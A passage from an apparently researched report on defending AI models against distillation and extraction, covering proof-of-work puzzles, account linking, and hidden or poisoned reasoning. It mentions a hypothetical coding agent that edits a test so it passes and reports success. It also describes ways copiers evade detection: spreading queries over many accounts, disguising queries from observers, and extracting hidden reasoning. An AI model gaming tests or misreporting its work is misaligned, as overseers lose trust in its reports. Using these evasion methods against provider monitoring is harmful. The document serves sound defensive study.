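A provider can require computation from callers as well as payment. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes making callers solve a puzzle before they receive an answer, with harder puzzles for callers whose queries reveal more about the model.

The puzzle comes from HashCash, a system similar to the one that secures Bitcoin. The server sends a string of characters, and the caller has to find a suffix that makes the combined string's hash begin with $k$ zero bits. A hash is a scrambled number that looks random, so the only practical method is trial and error, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average. Each additional zero bit doubles the work. The server can check the solution by computing one hash.

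To measure how much a query reveals, the provider trains a group of models on its own data and has them vote on the answer. If they all agree, the answer gives away little about any particular part of the training data. If they are nearly tied, it gives away more. The calculation adds random noise to the votes and estimates the probability that the leading class loses:

$$\frac12\sum_{i\ne i^*}\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

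Here $n_{i^*}$ is the number of votes for the leading class, $n_i$ is the number for class $i$, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The function erfc falls quickly toward zero as the gap between the votes grows. For CIFAR-10, Dziedzic and colleagues used 50 voting models and $\sigma=2$. A vote of 30 to 20 gives a probability of about 0.02%, while 27 to 23 gives 7.9%. A query with the second vote would require much more computation from the caller.

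The server adds up these costs for each user and compares the total with what an ordinary user would have accumulated after the same number of queries. If the difference is $x$, the required solving time grows as

$$f(x)=1.0075^x$$

so it doubles each time $x$ rises by about 93. The aim was to keep an honest user's total time below twice the original. These are the results for CIFAR-10, where the last column shows the accuracy of a student trained on the answers:

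| Caller | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Copier with pictures from another dataset | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Copier with generated pictures | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Copier with suitable pictures | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

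The honest user waited 23% longer, while the copier with pictures from another dataset waited 174 times as long. But the most successful copier had suitable pictures and had almost the same overhead as the honest user. It used MixMatch, a method that also learns from unlabeled pictures. In another set of runs, it reached 83.8% with only 1,000 queries, and the puzzles added less than two seconds.

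Even the long delays cost little. If a processor costs 5 cents an hour, 24 hours of work costs $1.20, and 34 days costs about $41. A copier can also solve many puzzles in parallel.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested copiers who knew about the defense. Choosing the queries that seemed to cost least usually produced a worse student. With suitable pictures, even a copier who knew each query's exact cost gained little, because the costs were all similar.

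Multiple accounts are a more serious problem. Suppose a copier's queries put one account 1,000 units above the ordinary total. Its next puzzle would take about 1,760 times the base amount of work. If the copier spreads the same queries over ten accounts, each is only 100 units above its own baseline, and its next puzzle takes only about twice the base amount. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that the copier still has to solve puzzles for every account, but those puzzles are much easier. They suggest basing each puzzle's difficulty on the individual query instead of the user's running total, and leave testing this to future work.

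These experiments covered only image classifiers. Someone distilling a language model can send the kinds of prompts that customers send, which resembles the case where the puzzles worked worst.

### Selling noisier versions for less

A seller could instead offer a cheap, inaccurate version to casual customers and charge much more for the accurate one. *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace* (Chen, Koutris and Kumar, 2018) works out which prices make this possible when customers buy copies of a trained model's parameters, not answers through an API. A broker trains the best model once, adds fresh random noise for each sale, and charges less for noisier copies. The buyer can choose a maximum price or a maximum error.

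Buyers can undercut the price of an accurate copy by averaging cheap, noisy ones. If each noisy copy costs $10 and has independent noise with variance 4, the average of four has variance 1, so nobody needs to pay more than $40 for a copy that accurate.

Chen and colleagues express this in terms of precision, $x=1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the total noise variance. When a buyer combines copies in the best way, their precisions add up. If accuracy means closeness to the original parameters, buyers can't profit from combining copies exactly when the price $p$ satisfies two conditions:

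$$p(x+y)\le p(x)+p(y),\qquad p(x)\le p(y)\ \text{ whenever }\ x\le y$$

Under the first condition, doubling the precision can at most double the price. Under the second, a more accurate copy never costs less than a less accurate one.

In an example from the paper, four equally large groups of buyers want precisions of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and will pay up to $100, $150, $280 and $350. The seller can't charge each group its maximum, because a buyer who wants a precision of 3 could combine copies with precisions of 1 and 2 for $250. If the seller keeps those two prices, it can charge at most $250 for a precision of 3 and $300 for a precision of 4. Average revenue per buyer then falls from $220 to $200. Finding the prices that maximize revenue is computationally hard in general, but Chen and colleagues give a fast approximation.

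The method has limited use for protecting a modern model. The survey *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) notes that it works only for models trained on strictly convex objectives, which have a single best solution. That includes some simple regressions but not neural networks. Selling the parameters also gives the buyer the model itself, which an API is meant to avoid.

The first condition is still relevant to API pricing. To deter copying, a provider would want to charge heavy users more per query, but customers can avoid the higher price by splitting their purchases across accounts. Suppose an account's first 1,000 queries each month cost one cent each and further queries cost $1 each. Making 10,000 queries in a month would cost $9,010 with one account but only $100 with ten. Splitting saves money unless each of the nine extra accounts costs at least $990.

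### When do two accounts belong to the same customer?

The effect of quotas, puzzles and rising prices depends on how much it costs a copier to appear to be a new customer, which is $a$ in the formula above. Suppose a provider wants account costs to add $10 million to the price of collecting 800,000 samples. If accounts last for 670 queries, each has to cost the copier about $8,400. If the provider can detect suspicious traffic and cut off a copier's accounts after ten queries, each account has to cost only $125, and honest customers can keep a much higher limit.

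Fraudulent accounts seem to cost far less than $8,400. Anthropic says Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. In February, Anthropic had described a single proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts, which hid distillation among other customers' requests.

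Providers try to make copying more expensive by linking accounts. Around November 2, 2026, OpenAI reportedly began limiting how many paid ChatGPT accounts can share a device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). The company also bans whole networks of accounts at once, removing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). OpenAI's stated aim is to give copiers less data, more slowly and at a higher cost. A network ban can raise that cost considerably because one carelessly run account may expose hundreds of others.

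Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that copiers exploited most. It can also require users it suspects to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. But the proxy services already create accounts under false identities, so how much these checks add to the cost of copying depends on how hard they are to pass this way.

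A provider can link only the accounts it can see. The Center for a New American Security explains that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud platform, the requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs or outputs with the model's developer. A copier who uses several platforms gets a separate allowance on each, and each company sees only part of the campaign. Privacy commitments and legal restrictions make it hard for the companies to combine their records.

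Even perfect identity checks would miss some copying, because the accounts involved may belong to different people. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that people used to reach Claude. A thousand programmers doing ordinary work through such a service could each stay within any reasonable limit, while its operator collects their conversations and sells them as training data.

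## What do these defenses cost honest users?

Every defense described so far has some downside for honest customers, but the experiments used different models and tests, so their figures are hard to compare. Bo Jiang's *DistillGuard* evaluated nine versions of some simple defenses with the same test.

### Nine defenses on one scale

The teacher, Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode turned off, answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 math problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang then altered the answers in nine ways and fine-tuned a smaller chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each altered set.

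Jiang sorts the defenses into three categories. For perturbation, another model paraphrased every response, lightly or heavily. For poisoning, the teacher replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of its responses with plausible wrong ones. For throttling, the API either returned only the final answer, without the working, or cut responses off at 512 or 1,024 tokens.

Two measures put the copier's loss and the customers' loss on the same scale:

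$$\text{DE}=\frac{S(\text{student, defended})}{S(\text{student, undefended})},\qquad \text{DC}=1-\frac{S(\text{teacher, defended})}{S(\text{teacher, undefended})}$$

$S$ is the score on a benchmark. Distillation effectiveness (DE) is the fraction of the student's score that remains under the defense. Distillation cost (DC) is the fraction of quality that customers lose. The table shows 1 − DE and DC as percentages, so every column measures a loss. The averages cover MATH-500, a programming test called HumanEval+, and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations.

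| Defense | Student's loss, math | Customers' loss, math | Student's loss, average | Customers' loss, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light paraphrase | 2.7 | about 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Medium paraphrase | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Heavy paraphrase | −2.4 | 7.9 | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| 5% wrong answers | 1.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 15% wrong answers | 3.2 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 30% wrong answers | 1.8 | 23.5 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
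| Working removed | 53.7 | 83.9 | 18.9 | 31.1 |
| 512-token limit | 5.0 | 13.0 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 1,024-token limit | 0.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

On average, seven of the nine defenses hurt customers more than they hurt the copier, and the other two hardly affected either. With 30% wrong answers, customers' math accuracy fell from 78.4% to about 60%, while that of the copier's student model fell from 67.8% to 66.6%. Paraphrasing lowered customers' scores on the programming test by 9% to 12%, because the paraphraser sometimes broke working code.

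Removing the working from answers was the only defense that did the student model much harm, and it did so only in mathematics. The student trained on those answers scored 31.4%, which Jiang says is worse than before distillation, so someone trying to copy the model would discard the student.

The customers' loss in that row is probably larger than hiding reasoning alone would cause. Their math accuracy fell to 12.6%, but deleting the working after the teacher has finished shouldn't change a correct final answer. Perhaps the deletion step often removed the answer as well.

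The small student losses are also weak evidence. Differences of a few points could be due to chance, especially on HumanEval+, which has only 164 problems. The student was already a capable chat model, and if it gained little from training on the undefended answers, no defense could have removed much of that gain.

### The right label and the wrong decision

None of these benchmarks measures damage to probabilities, which many customers use to make decisions. Suppose a clinic uses an image classifier to screen photographs of moles and orders a biopsy when the chance of melanoma is at least 10%. For one patient, the classifier's original scores are 80% harmless mole, 15% melanoma and 5% wart. A defense with an L1 limit of 0.2 could change these to 80%, 5% and 15%. The top label is still "harmless mole", so measured accuracy doesn't change, but the patient doesn't get the biopsy. If the defense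 always alters the same picture in the same way, as MAD does, submitting the photograph again won't reveal the error.

The reverse sigmoid, which flattens confident scores, could do even more damage. Suppose a lender's classifier has two classes, "repays" and "defaults", and the provider uses the settings from the earlier example ($\beta=1$, $\gamma=0.2$):

| True risk of default | Returned risk of default |
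|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30.0% |
| 2% | 20.5% |
| 20% | 26.9% |

All three applicants keep the top label "repays". A lender that rejects anyone with a returned risk above 5% would reject every applicant, because the returned risk never falls below 19%. Raising the threshold to 28% would admit the applicant with a 20% risk and reject the one with a 0.1% risk.

Ordinary classifiers are often miscalibrated too, meaning that their scores don't match how often the predicted events happen. A customer can usually correct this by comparing past scores with outcomes, but only if higher scores still mean higher risk, and the reverse sigmoid doesn't preserve that order.

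### Losing ways to check a model

When a language-model provider withdraws log-probabilities, customers lose a cheap way to estimate how uncertain an output is. For example, a program that extracts totals from invoices could use log-probabilities to flag uncertain totals for human review. Without them, the program can prompt the model for a confidence estimate, which may not be reliable, or process each invoice ten times and check whether the totals agree, which costs about ten times as much.

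Rare behavior becomes much harder for outside evaluators to measure. Suppose a model has to answer "yes" or "no" to a dangerous request and gives "yes" a probability of 0.01%. A list of the top 20 log-probabilities would probably show this in one call. An evaluator who sees only text would need about 30,000 calls for a 95% chance of getting a single "yes":

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{30{,}000}\approx 0.95$$

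When a provider hides a model's reasoning, users lose another way to check the model. For example, a coding agent that can't fix a bug might change the test so that it passes, then report success. The full trace might reveal that decision, but a user who sees only a summary might learn just that the agent "updated the tests". The provider can still monitor the full trace, but everyone else has to trust the provider to do so. If the traces are poisoned, a reader who finds nonsense in one can't tell whether the model malfunctioned or the defense caused it.

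For Claude 4 models, Anthropic had a different model summarize their reasoning and told customers who needed the full version to contact its sales team. Outside researchers therefore needed the company's permission to study the full reasoning. Anthropic also bills customers for reasoning as output, even when the API doesn't return the text.

The hidden text may also contain private information. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* warns that a user who inspects a transcript can't see private details in the encrypted reasoning. Anthropic says limiting the encrypted reasoning to the account that created it helps protect people who share or leak a transcript.

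### Is it acceptable to degrade answers in secret?

Customers can work around a restriction they know about, or choose another provider. Secret changes take away that choice.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. The company confirmed the leak and blamed human error, according to *Inside Claude Code*. alex000kim (2026), a blogger who uses the program daily, found an anti-distillation setting in the code. When the setting is on, Claude Code sends Anthropic's server a request to add fake tool definitions to the model's instructions, without notifying the user. A student model trained on recordings of this traffic might learn to call tools that don't exist.

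The leaked code runs on the customer's computer, but the decoys come from the server, so the leak doesn't show what the decoys were, how many sessions received them or whether they affected anyone's work. The decoys could at least take up space in the model's context, and the model might try to use one.

A copier could avoid the decoys by deleting one field from each request or by using another company's cloud platform. According to alex000kim, anyone serious about distilling the model would find such workarounds after reading the source code for about an hour. The code also contained a feature that summarizes what the model writes between tool calls. Libon and colleagues count both the decoys and the summaries as deployed defenses, but alex000kim found that the summaries applied only to Anthropic's own staff.

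A better-documented case of secret degradation concerned AI research, not distillation. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card, a document about the model's safety, disclosed that Fable would secretly give weaker help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. When it suspected distillation, by contrast, it notified the user and had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the request.

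*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected strongly to the limits. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Anthropic apologized and promised to make the restriction visible.

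*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for making the safeguard invisible. The company said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the switch to a visible safeguard.

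*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) gives a related argument for secrecy. Automated attacks try many versions of a prompt and keep the ones that get past a filter, and a visible notice shows the attacker which versions failed. But secrecy prevents honest users from reporting mistakes, so the provider loses information it needs to correct them. The safeguard could also expand without anyone outside noticing. Several safety researchers couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the restriction and hesitated to use Fable at all.

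A reader's comment on that essay shows why it matters to tell users about a switch. Claude switched to the weaker model while the reader was checking the mathematics in a published AI paper, and the answers were good enough that the reader wouldn't have noticed without the message.

Secrecy may also work poorly against organized copiers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, says these campaigns include "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". Few ordinary customers test answers this carefully, so they may be more likely than copiers to accept degraded answers.

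### Does it help to target only suspected copiers?

A provider could degrade answers only for accounts it suspects. This partly addresses the objection to degraded answers, because someone who has broken the terms of service has a weak claim to good ones. But a wrongly suspected customer hasn't agreed to worse answers and can't appeal if the change is secret. That customer loses one answer to an open refusal, while a secretly bad answer can also spoil whatever they build on it.

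The number of customers affected would depend on the detector. 许 reports that in October 2026, Anthropic gave a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. If that rate is the share of honest requests blocked, more than half of the blocked requests could still be honest. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, and the classifier blocks 90% of those and 0.1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 extraction attempts and 999 honest requests.

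A customer is more likely to be wrongly blocked during a long task. If a coding agent makes 200 requests and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a wrongful block, the chance of at least one is about 18%. In practice, wrongful blocks probably cluster among customers whose work resembles extraction. 许 says the classifier has blocked attempts to make Claude translate its earlier reasoning or write it inside particular tags. A developer might ask for something similar while debugging a program.

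Customers can also pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. On September 24, Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. According to 许, this is meant to make repeated extraction attempts more expensive. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that the charge can apply even if the block comes before Claude answers. Each charge is small, but the customer gets nothing for it, and refunding confirmed mistakes would be fairer.

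Anthropic acknowledges that these changes affect legitimate users and that some developers have had to update their software. They had to because Anthropic now applies its rule against editing earlier parts of a conversation to every API account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says such edits could make Claude decrypt and print its hidden reasoning. But honest programs also edit conversations, for example to shorten a long history or change the available tools. Under the new rule, these requests return an error unless the developer lets the API discard the affected reasoning. Discarding it can greatly increase the number of output tokens. Anthropic offers its own tools for both tasks.

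Providers bear costs too. According to 许, Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away copiers who would have paid for trillions of tokens. Anthropic argues that the industry's incentives favor doing nothing, since defenses are expensive and copiers are paying customers.

Open refusals can reduce the harm of a false positive. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes refusals that include the category of the suspected violation and an explanation. Developers can automatically retry the request on another Claude model, usually with a credit so that they don't pay some of the prompt costs twice. An open refusal also gives a copier some feedback, but a wrongly blocked customer knows what happened and can still get an answer.

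### Who pays for each defense?

| Defense | Who pays | In what form |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded or withheld scores | Customers who rank cases or review doubtful ones | Ties, lost small probabilities, no warning of doubt |
| Altered scores | Customers who act above a threshold, and the people they serve | Wrong decisions despite a correct top label |
| No log-probabilities | Developers and outside evaluators | More queries and weaker estimates of uncertainty |
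| Poisoned text | Everyone who receives it | Wrong answers, unreadable reasoning, sometimes slower responses |
| Rewritten reasoning | People who read it to check answers | Harder text and missing signs of doubt |
| Hidden reasoning | Customers and outside researchers | Charges for unseen text, less chance to spot errors or misbehavior |
| Secret degradation of suspects | Wrongly suspected customers | Worse answers without notice or appeal |
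| Visible blocking | Wrongly blocked customers | Interrupted work and sometimes a charge |
| Limits on editing conversations | Developers of agents | Errors, software changes, extra tokens |
| Quotas, puzzles and identity checks | Heavy users and new customers | Delays, computing time, personal information |
| Banning copiers | The provider | Lost revenue |

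## Can useful outputs be hard to distill in principle?

A provider could avoid most of these drawbacks if its outputs helped customers but taught a student model nothing. None of the defenses described so far produces such outputs. Researchers may not have found the right method, or such outputs may be impossible. Learning theory and cryptography give part of the answer.

### A correct answer is also a correct label

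When an API correctly says that a mushroom is poisonous, the answer that helps a customer also gives a copier a labeled training example. Fang and colleagues' method is designed to remove whatever a teacher's scores reveal beyond the correct label, but even if it fully succeeded, the copier would still have the label. Giving some wrong answers at random doesn't help much either. For yes-or-no classifiers, *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that a copier can average out such errors with only a logarithmic factor more queries.

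The same goes for explanations. A proof that shows a researcher why each step follows from the last also teaches a student model which step to write next. *The Distillation Game* extends the point to tool use, error corrections and feedback, all of which a copier can collect as training data.

A standard result shows how far correct answers can take a copier. Suppose the teacher is one of $|F|$ possible models, and the copier looks for any model in that set that reproduces all the answers collected so far. A model that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs passes one random check with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it is unlikely to pass thousands. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, give a number of answers that is always enough:

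$$m=\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|F|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the copier accepts. The formula holds even if the API returns only the last token of a long chain of reasoning. For a teacher with a billion 16-bit parameters, $\ln|F|$ is about 11 billion, so matching it on 99% of inputs takes at most about 2.2 trillion answers. Real copiers get useful results with far fewer.

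*OML* (2024), a proposal for letting owners control the models they distribute, includes a similar theorem: no scheme of its kind is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited queries and computing power.

### The dual-use argument

Javaheri and colleagues argue that defenses that act on one response at a time probably can't prevent distillation, because useful answers are "dual-use": they serve customers and copiers alike. Their argument has roughly these steps:

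1. To be useful, a response has to contain most of the information in the reasoning behind it.
2. Anyone who has that information can rebuild an approximate reasoning trace.
3. An approximate trace is good enough, because reinforcement learning later makes the student reliable.
4. A single request doesn't show whether it comes from a customer or a copier.
5. Providers can't make responses much less useful, because customers would switch to a competitor.

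Therefore, no defense that acts on single responses can prevent distillation without an unacceptable cost to customers.

Tasks differ in how much of the reasoning a response must contain. Someone who asks for a proof wants the reasoning itself, but a user can benefit from a flight booking or a bug fix without knowing what the model tried first.

Rebuilding a trace worked on short math problems, but nobody has shown that it works on long tasks.

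The evidence that approximate traces are good enough is mixed and comes mainly from students with three billion parameters. In *The Distillation Game*, students also gained some ability from commercial models' summaries without any special technique. But in OpenAI's experiment, a student still learned clearly more from full traces than from summaries, even after light reinforcement learning.

It is hard to dispute that a single request reveals little about its sender, unless it is an obvious attempt to extract hidden reasoning. But the conclusion applies only to requests viewed one at a time. A provider can also look at many requests together, and Javaheri and colleagues recommend developing defenses that do so.

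The claim about competition is too strong. Competition limits how much a provider can withhold, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hide their models' reasoning and still have customers.

The argument therefore gives good reason to think that no defense of this kind can stop all distillation. It doesn't show that such defenses can't reduce what a student learns. It also relies on the assumption that having information means being able to use it, which isn't always true.

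### A useful function that nobody can copy

*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) showed how to build pseudorandom functions. Anyone with such a function's secret key can quickly compute its value for any input. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from one that assigns values at random, even after querying as many inputs as time allows. That also rules out predicting the function's value for a new input, since successful predictions would reveal the difference.

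The construction uses a generator that stretches one random-looking string into two of the same length. It computes the value for the input 101 by starting with the key and applying the generator three times, keeping the right half for each 1 and the left half for each 0. A 128-bit input takes only 128 steps, although there are $2^{128}$ possible inputs.

Suppose a theater runs an API that uses such a function to turn each ticket number into a code, so that staff at the door can recognize forgeries. Every code is correct and useful, but a forger who has collected a million of them still can't work out the next one. Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions* mentions a similar use, authenticating messages.

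The forger has enough information. A 128-bit key allows $2^{128}$ possible functions, so by the formula above, about 18,700 codes are enough to identify a function that matches 99% of the theater's codes (with $\delta=0.01$). But finding that function could mean trying every key, which would take about $10^{22}$ years at a billion keys per second. The protection comes from the difficulty of this computation. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

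A neural network can simulate any small logic circuit, so it can compute a pseudorandom function. Some neural networks therefore answer every query correctly even though no efficient learner can copy them.

### Could a language model work like this?

The theater's codes are safe because no code helps anyone predict the next one. People value language models, by contrast, because the patterns they have learned carry over to new questions. The model learned those patterns from examples, so an efficient algorithm can learn them, and the finished model can label more examples of the same kind. A network would contain a pseudorandom function only if someone built it in.

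This reasoning leaves two openings for a defender. First, the teacher may have learned from better material than its API returns, such as full solutions or billions of scored attempts. A copier who sees only final answers might have to repeat much of that work, in which case distillation would save little effort.

Arbitrary facts are the other kind of output that is hard to distill. If a chemistry model has memorized 50,000 unpublished measurements that follow no pattern, a copier has to ask for each one. This doesn't protect the model's general skill at chemistry. A provider also can't protect a proof by attaching an unpredictable code to it, because the copier can delete the code.

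There is also direct evidence that language models have structure a copier could exploit. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) consider a table of a model's logits, with a row for each opening text and a column for each possible continuation. If the table has rank $d$, every row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ rows, so anyone who knows those rows and the right weights can work out how the model would continue any opening. Golowich and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any model whose table is close enough to low rank, if it can request logits after any text.

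The theorem doesn't quite cover real models. It requires the error of a rank-$d$ approximation to fall like $1/d^{C}$ for some large $C$. For OLMo2-1b, a language model with a billion parameters, the error fell only like $1/d^{0.1}$, so halving it would take about 1,000 times the rank. Still, a simplified version of the algorithm learned from a very small model, trained on children's stories, to write readable sentences.

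In theory, withholding logits could make a model impossible to copy efficiently. Even a model of rank 2 can contain a "noisy parity" problem. A parity function computes whether a secret selection of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, and noise makes some of the answers wrong. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn such a function from random examples. Many student models have learned well from text alone, however, which suggests that ordinary language tasks seldom contain such problems. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) gives an efficient way to copy a related class of models by querying them for continuations of chosen openings, but Golowich and colleagues consider hidden Markov models, a standard example from that class, too simple to produce meaningful language.

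### Can a provider recognize queries meant for copying?

A provider that can't make its answers impossible to learn from might still refuse to answer clients who are trying to copy its model. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) studies defenses that look for signs of copying in a client's queries. Such a defense is "complete" if honest clients can use the model freely, and "sound" if it catches copiers before they can reconstruct the model.

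The difficulty is that a copier can disguise the queries. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, developed a method in which every query looks random to an observer but still tells the copier something specific. Suppose the model is a parity function that reports 1 when exactly one of the first two bits is a 1. The copier doesn't know this, and wants the value for 1000 without asking for it openly:

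| String | Bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Random query A | 0110 | 1 |
| Random query B | 1011 | 1 |
| A and B combined | 1101 | 0 |
| Mask, after flipping a random bit | 1111 | Probably still 0 |
| Query the copier wants to make | 1000 | ? |
| Query the copier sends, combined with the mask | 0111 | 1 |

To combine two strings, the copier writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. A parity function's values for the two strings combine in the same way. The mask's value is probably 0 and the API returns 1 for the disguised query, so the value for 1000 is probably 1, which is correct. The function happens to ignore the flipped bit. Otherwise the result would have been wrong, so the copier repeats the process with new masks and accepts the majority answer.

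The random flip hides the query. An observer could otherwise find the combination by solving linear equations, but with the flip and strings of hundreds of bits, the observer would have to solve a noisy parity problem.

Canetti and Karchmer extended the method to decision trees, and Karchmer used it to prove a limit on defenses. If a model is equivalent to a decision tree of moderate size, no efficient defense that only monitors queries can be sound and also satisfy a basic form of completeness. The proof assumes that noisy parity is hard even for algorithms that run much longer than efficient ones.

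The theorem doesn't cover defenses that use other evidence, such as payment details, or that charge more or alter the answers. It is also about decision trees, not language models. The disguised queries in the example look like random bits, and a provider could block such prompts without inconveniencing many customers. For the result to apply to a chat API, the disguised queries would have to read like ordinary questions.

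But attackers seldom need to disguise their queries to copy a language model, because ordinary questions already produce good training data. Karchmer also describes how a defense can be provably secure when a model is hard to learn from honest clients' queries, but language models don't appear to meet that condition.

OpenAI is more optimistic. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July 2026 that public concern about distillation was reasonable, but that "in terms of solving it, ultimately, there is a technical question". The company looks for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. These methods detect unusual behavior but don't make the answers harder to learn from. Detection could work even if the dual-use argument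 is right about single responses, but only if copiers keep behaving differently from customers.

### Students may need the steps

One possible difference is that people can often use an answer without the steps, while a student model learns much better with them. Joshi and colleagues give this a theoretical basis. They consider a simple generator that writes $T$ tokens one after another, the last of which is the answer. $D$ is its VC dimension, a measure of how many different behaviors such a generator can have. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the guarantees are:

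| | Answers only | All steps shown |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | $D\times T$ | $D\times\log T$ |
| Computation, for linear thresholds | Intractable | Efficient |

With 1,000 steps, showing all of them reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of roughly 100. For some generators, the number of examples must grow with $T$ if the learner sees only the answers. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that when a learner receives one example at a time, its number of mistakes can grow with the length of the reasoning if it sees only the last token, but not if it sees every token.

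The generators in the second row add up weighted bits and write a 1 if the total is high enough. When the steps are visible, each one gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy, and standard software can solve thousands of these together. When the steps are hidden, an efficient learner would break widely used cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of reversing RSA encryption.

These theorems describe a learner with no prior knowledge. A copier starts with a pretrained model that can already write plausible steps, and can use reinforcement learning to find steps that lead to the known answers. The advantage of hiding the steps may therefore shrink as student models improve, but longer tasks have more hidden steps to reconstruct.

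To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could train increasingly capable students on either visible outputs or full traces, give both groups the same extensive reinforcement learning, and compare them on tasks of different lengths. The asymmetry holds if the gap between the groups stays wide for the strongest students. The asymmetry can't help much, though, when customers want the steps themselves. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) likens learning from answers to seeing only an expert's polished proofs, but a polished proof still contains a complete argument, even though it omits the false starts.

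### Copiers may need more answers

Copying a model takes thousands of good answers, while a customer with one question needs only one. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* is designed to exploit this difference by giving related responses to different accounts that ask similar questions. It derives the random numbers behind each response from the prompt's topic and the number of times the account has already asked about that topic.

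In the simplest version, which has no prompts, every account receives the same sequence of responses. A copier with 50 accounts that each make 1,000 requests gets only 1,000 distinct responses instead of 50,000. The theoretical bound on the student's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent responses, so the defense makes the bound about seven times as large.

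The advantage is smaller when a copier's prompts cover many topics, and it disappears if a few answers are enough. The s1 project, for example, needed only 1,000 traces. Improving models could weaken this asymmetry, because better students may learn from fewer examples and honest customers who run agents send more requests. To test this, one could measure how many answers each new generation of students needs to gain a given amount of skill, and compare that with how many the busiest honest customers use. If the two numbers converge, counting queries will no longer distinguish copiers from honest customers.

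### Refusal and delay

A provider can avoid the dual-use problem by refusing a whole subject, but legitimate users then lose access to it too. Refusal works only if a student can't learn the skill from answers on other subjects. A student trained on ordinary programming answers might learn much of what it needs to find security flaws, even if the teacher never discusses them. Researchers could check this by training a student on everything the provider still answers and testing it on the refused subject. They would have to repeat the test for each new teacher, since a more capable one might teach more transferable skills.

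A defense can also be worthwhile even if it only slows copiers down. Under the simplest version of *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, a copier with 50 accounts would have to send 50 times as many requests from each account to collect the same number of independent responses. Sending them faster would make the accounts easier to detect. At the old rate, a week's collection would take almost a year, and the provider might have released a better model by then.

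Evidence that a defense delays copying would be a longer gap between a model's release and the first copy that matches it on the copied tasks. Researchers would have to compare the gap before and after the defense came into use, and allow for the copiers' own research and computing power. Delay protects a provider's commercial lead better when models improve faster, because a late copy is then further behind the provider's newest model. It does less for safety, because a copy that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous a year later, though governments and companies would have had that year to prepare.
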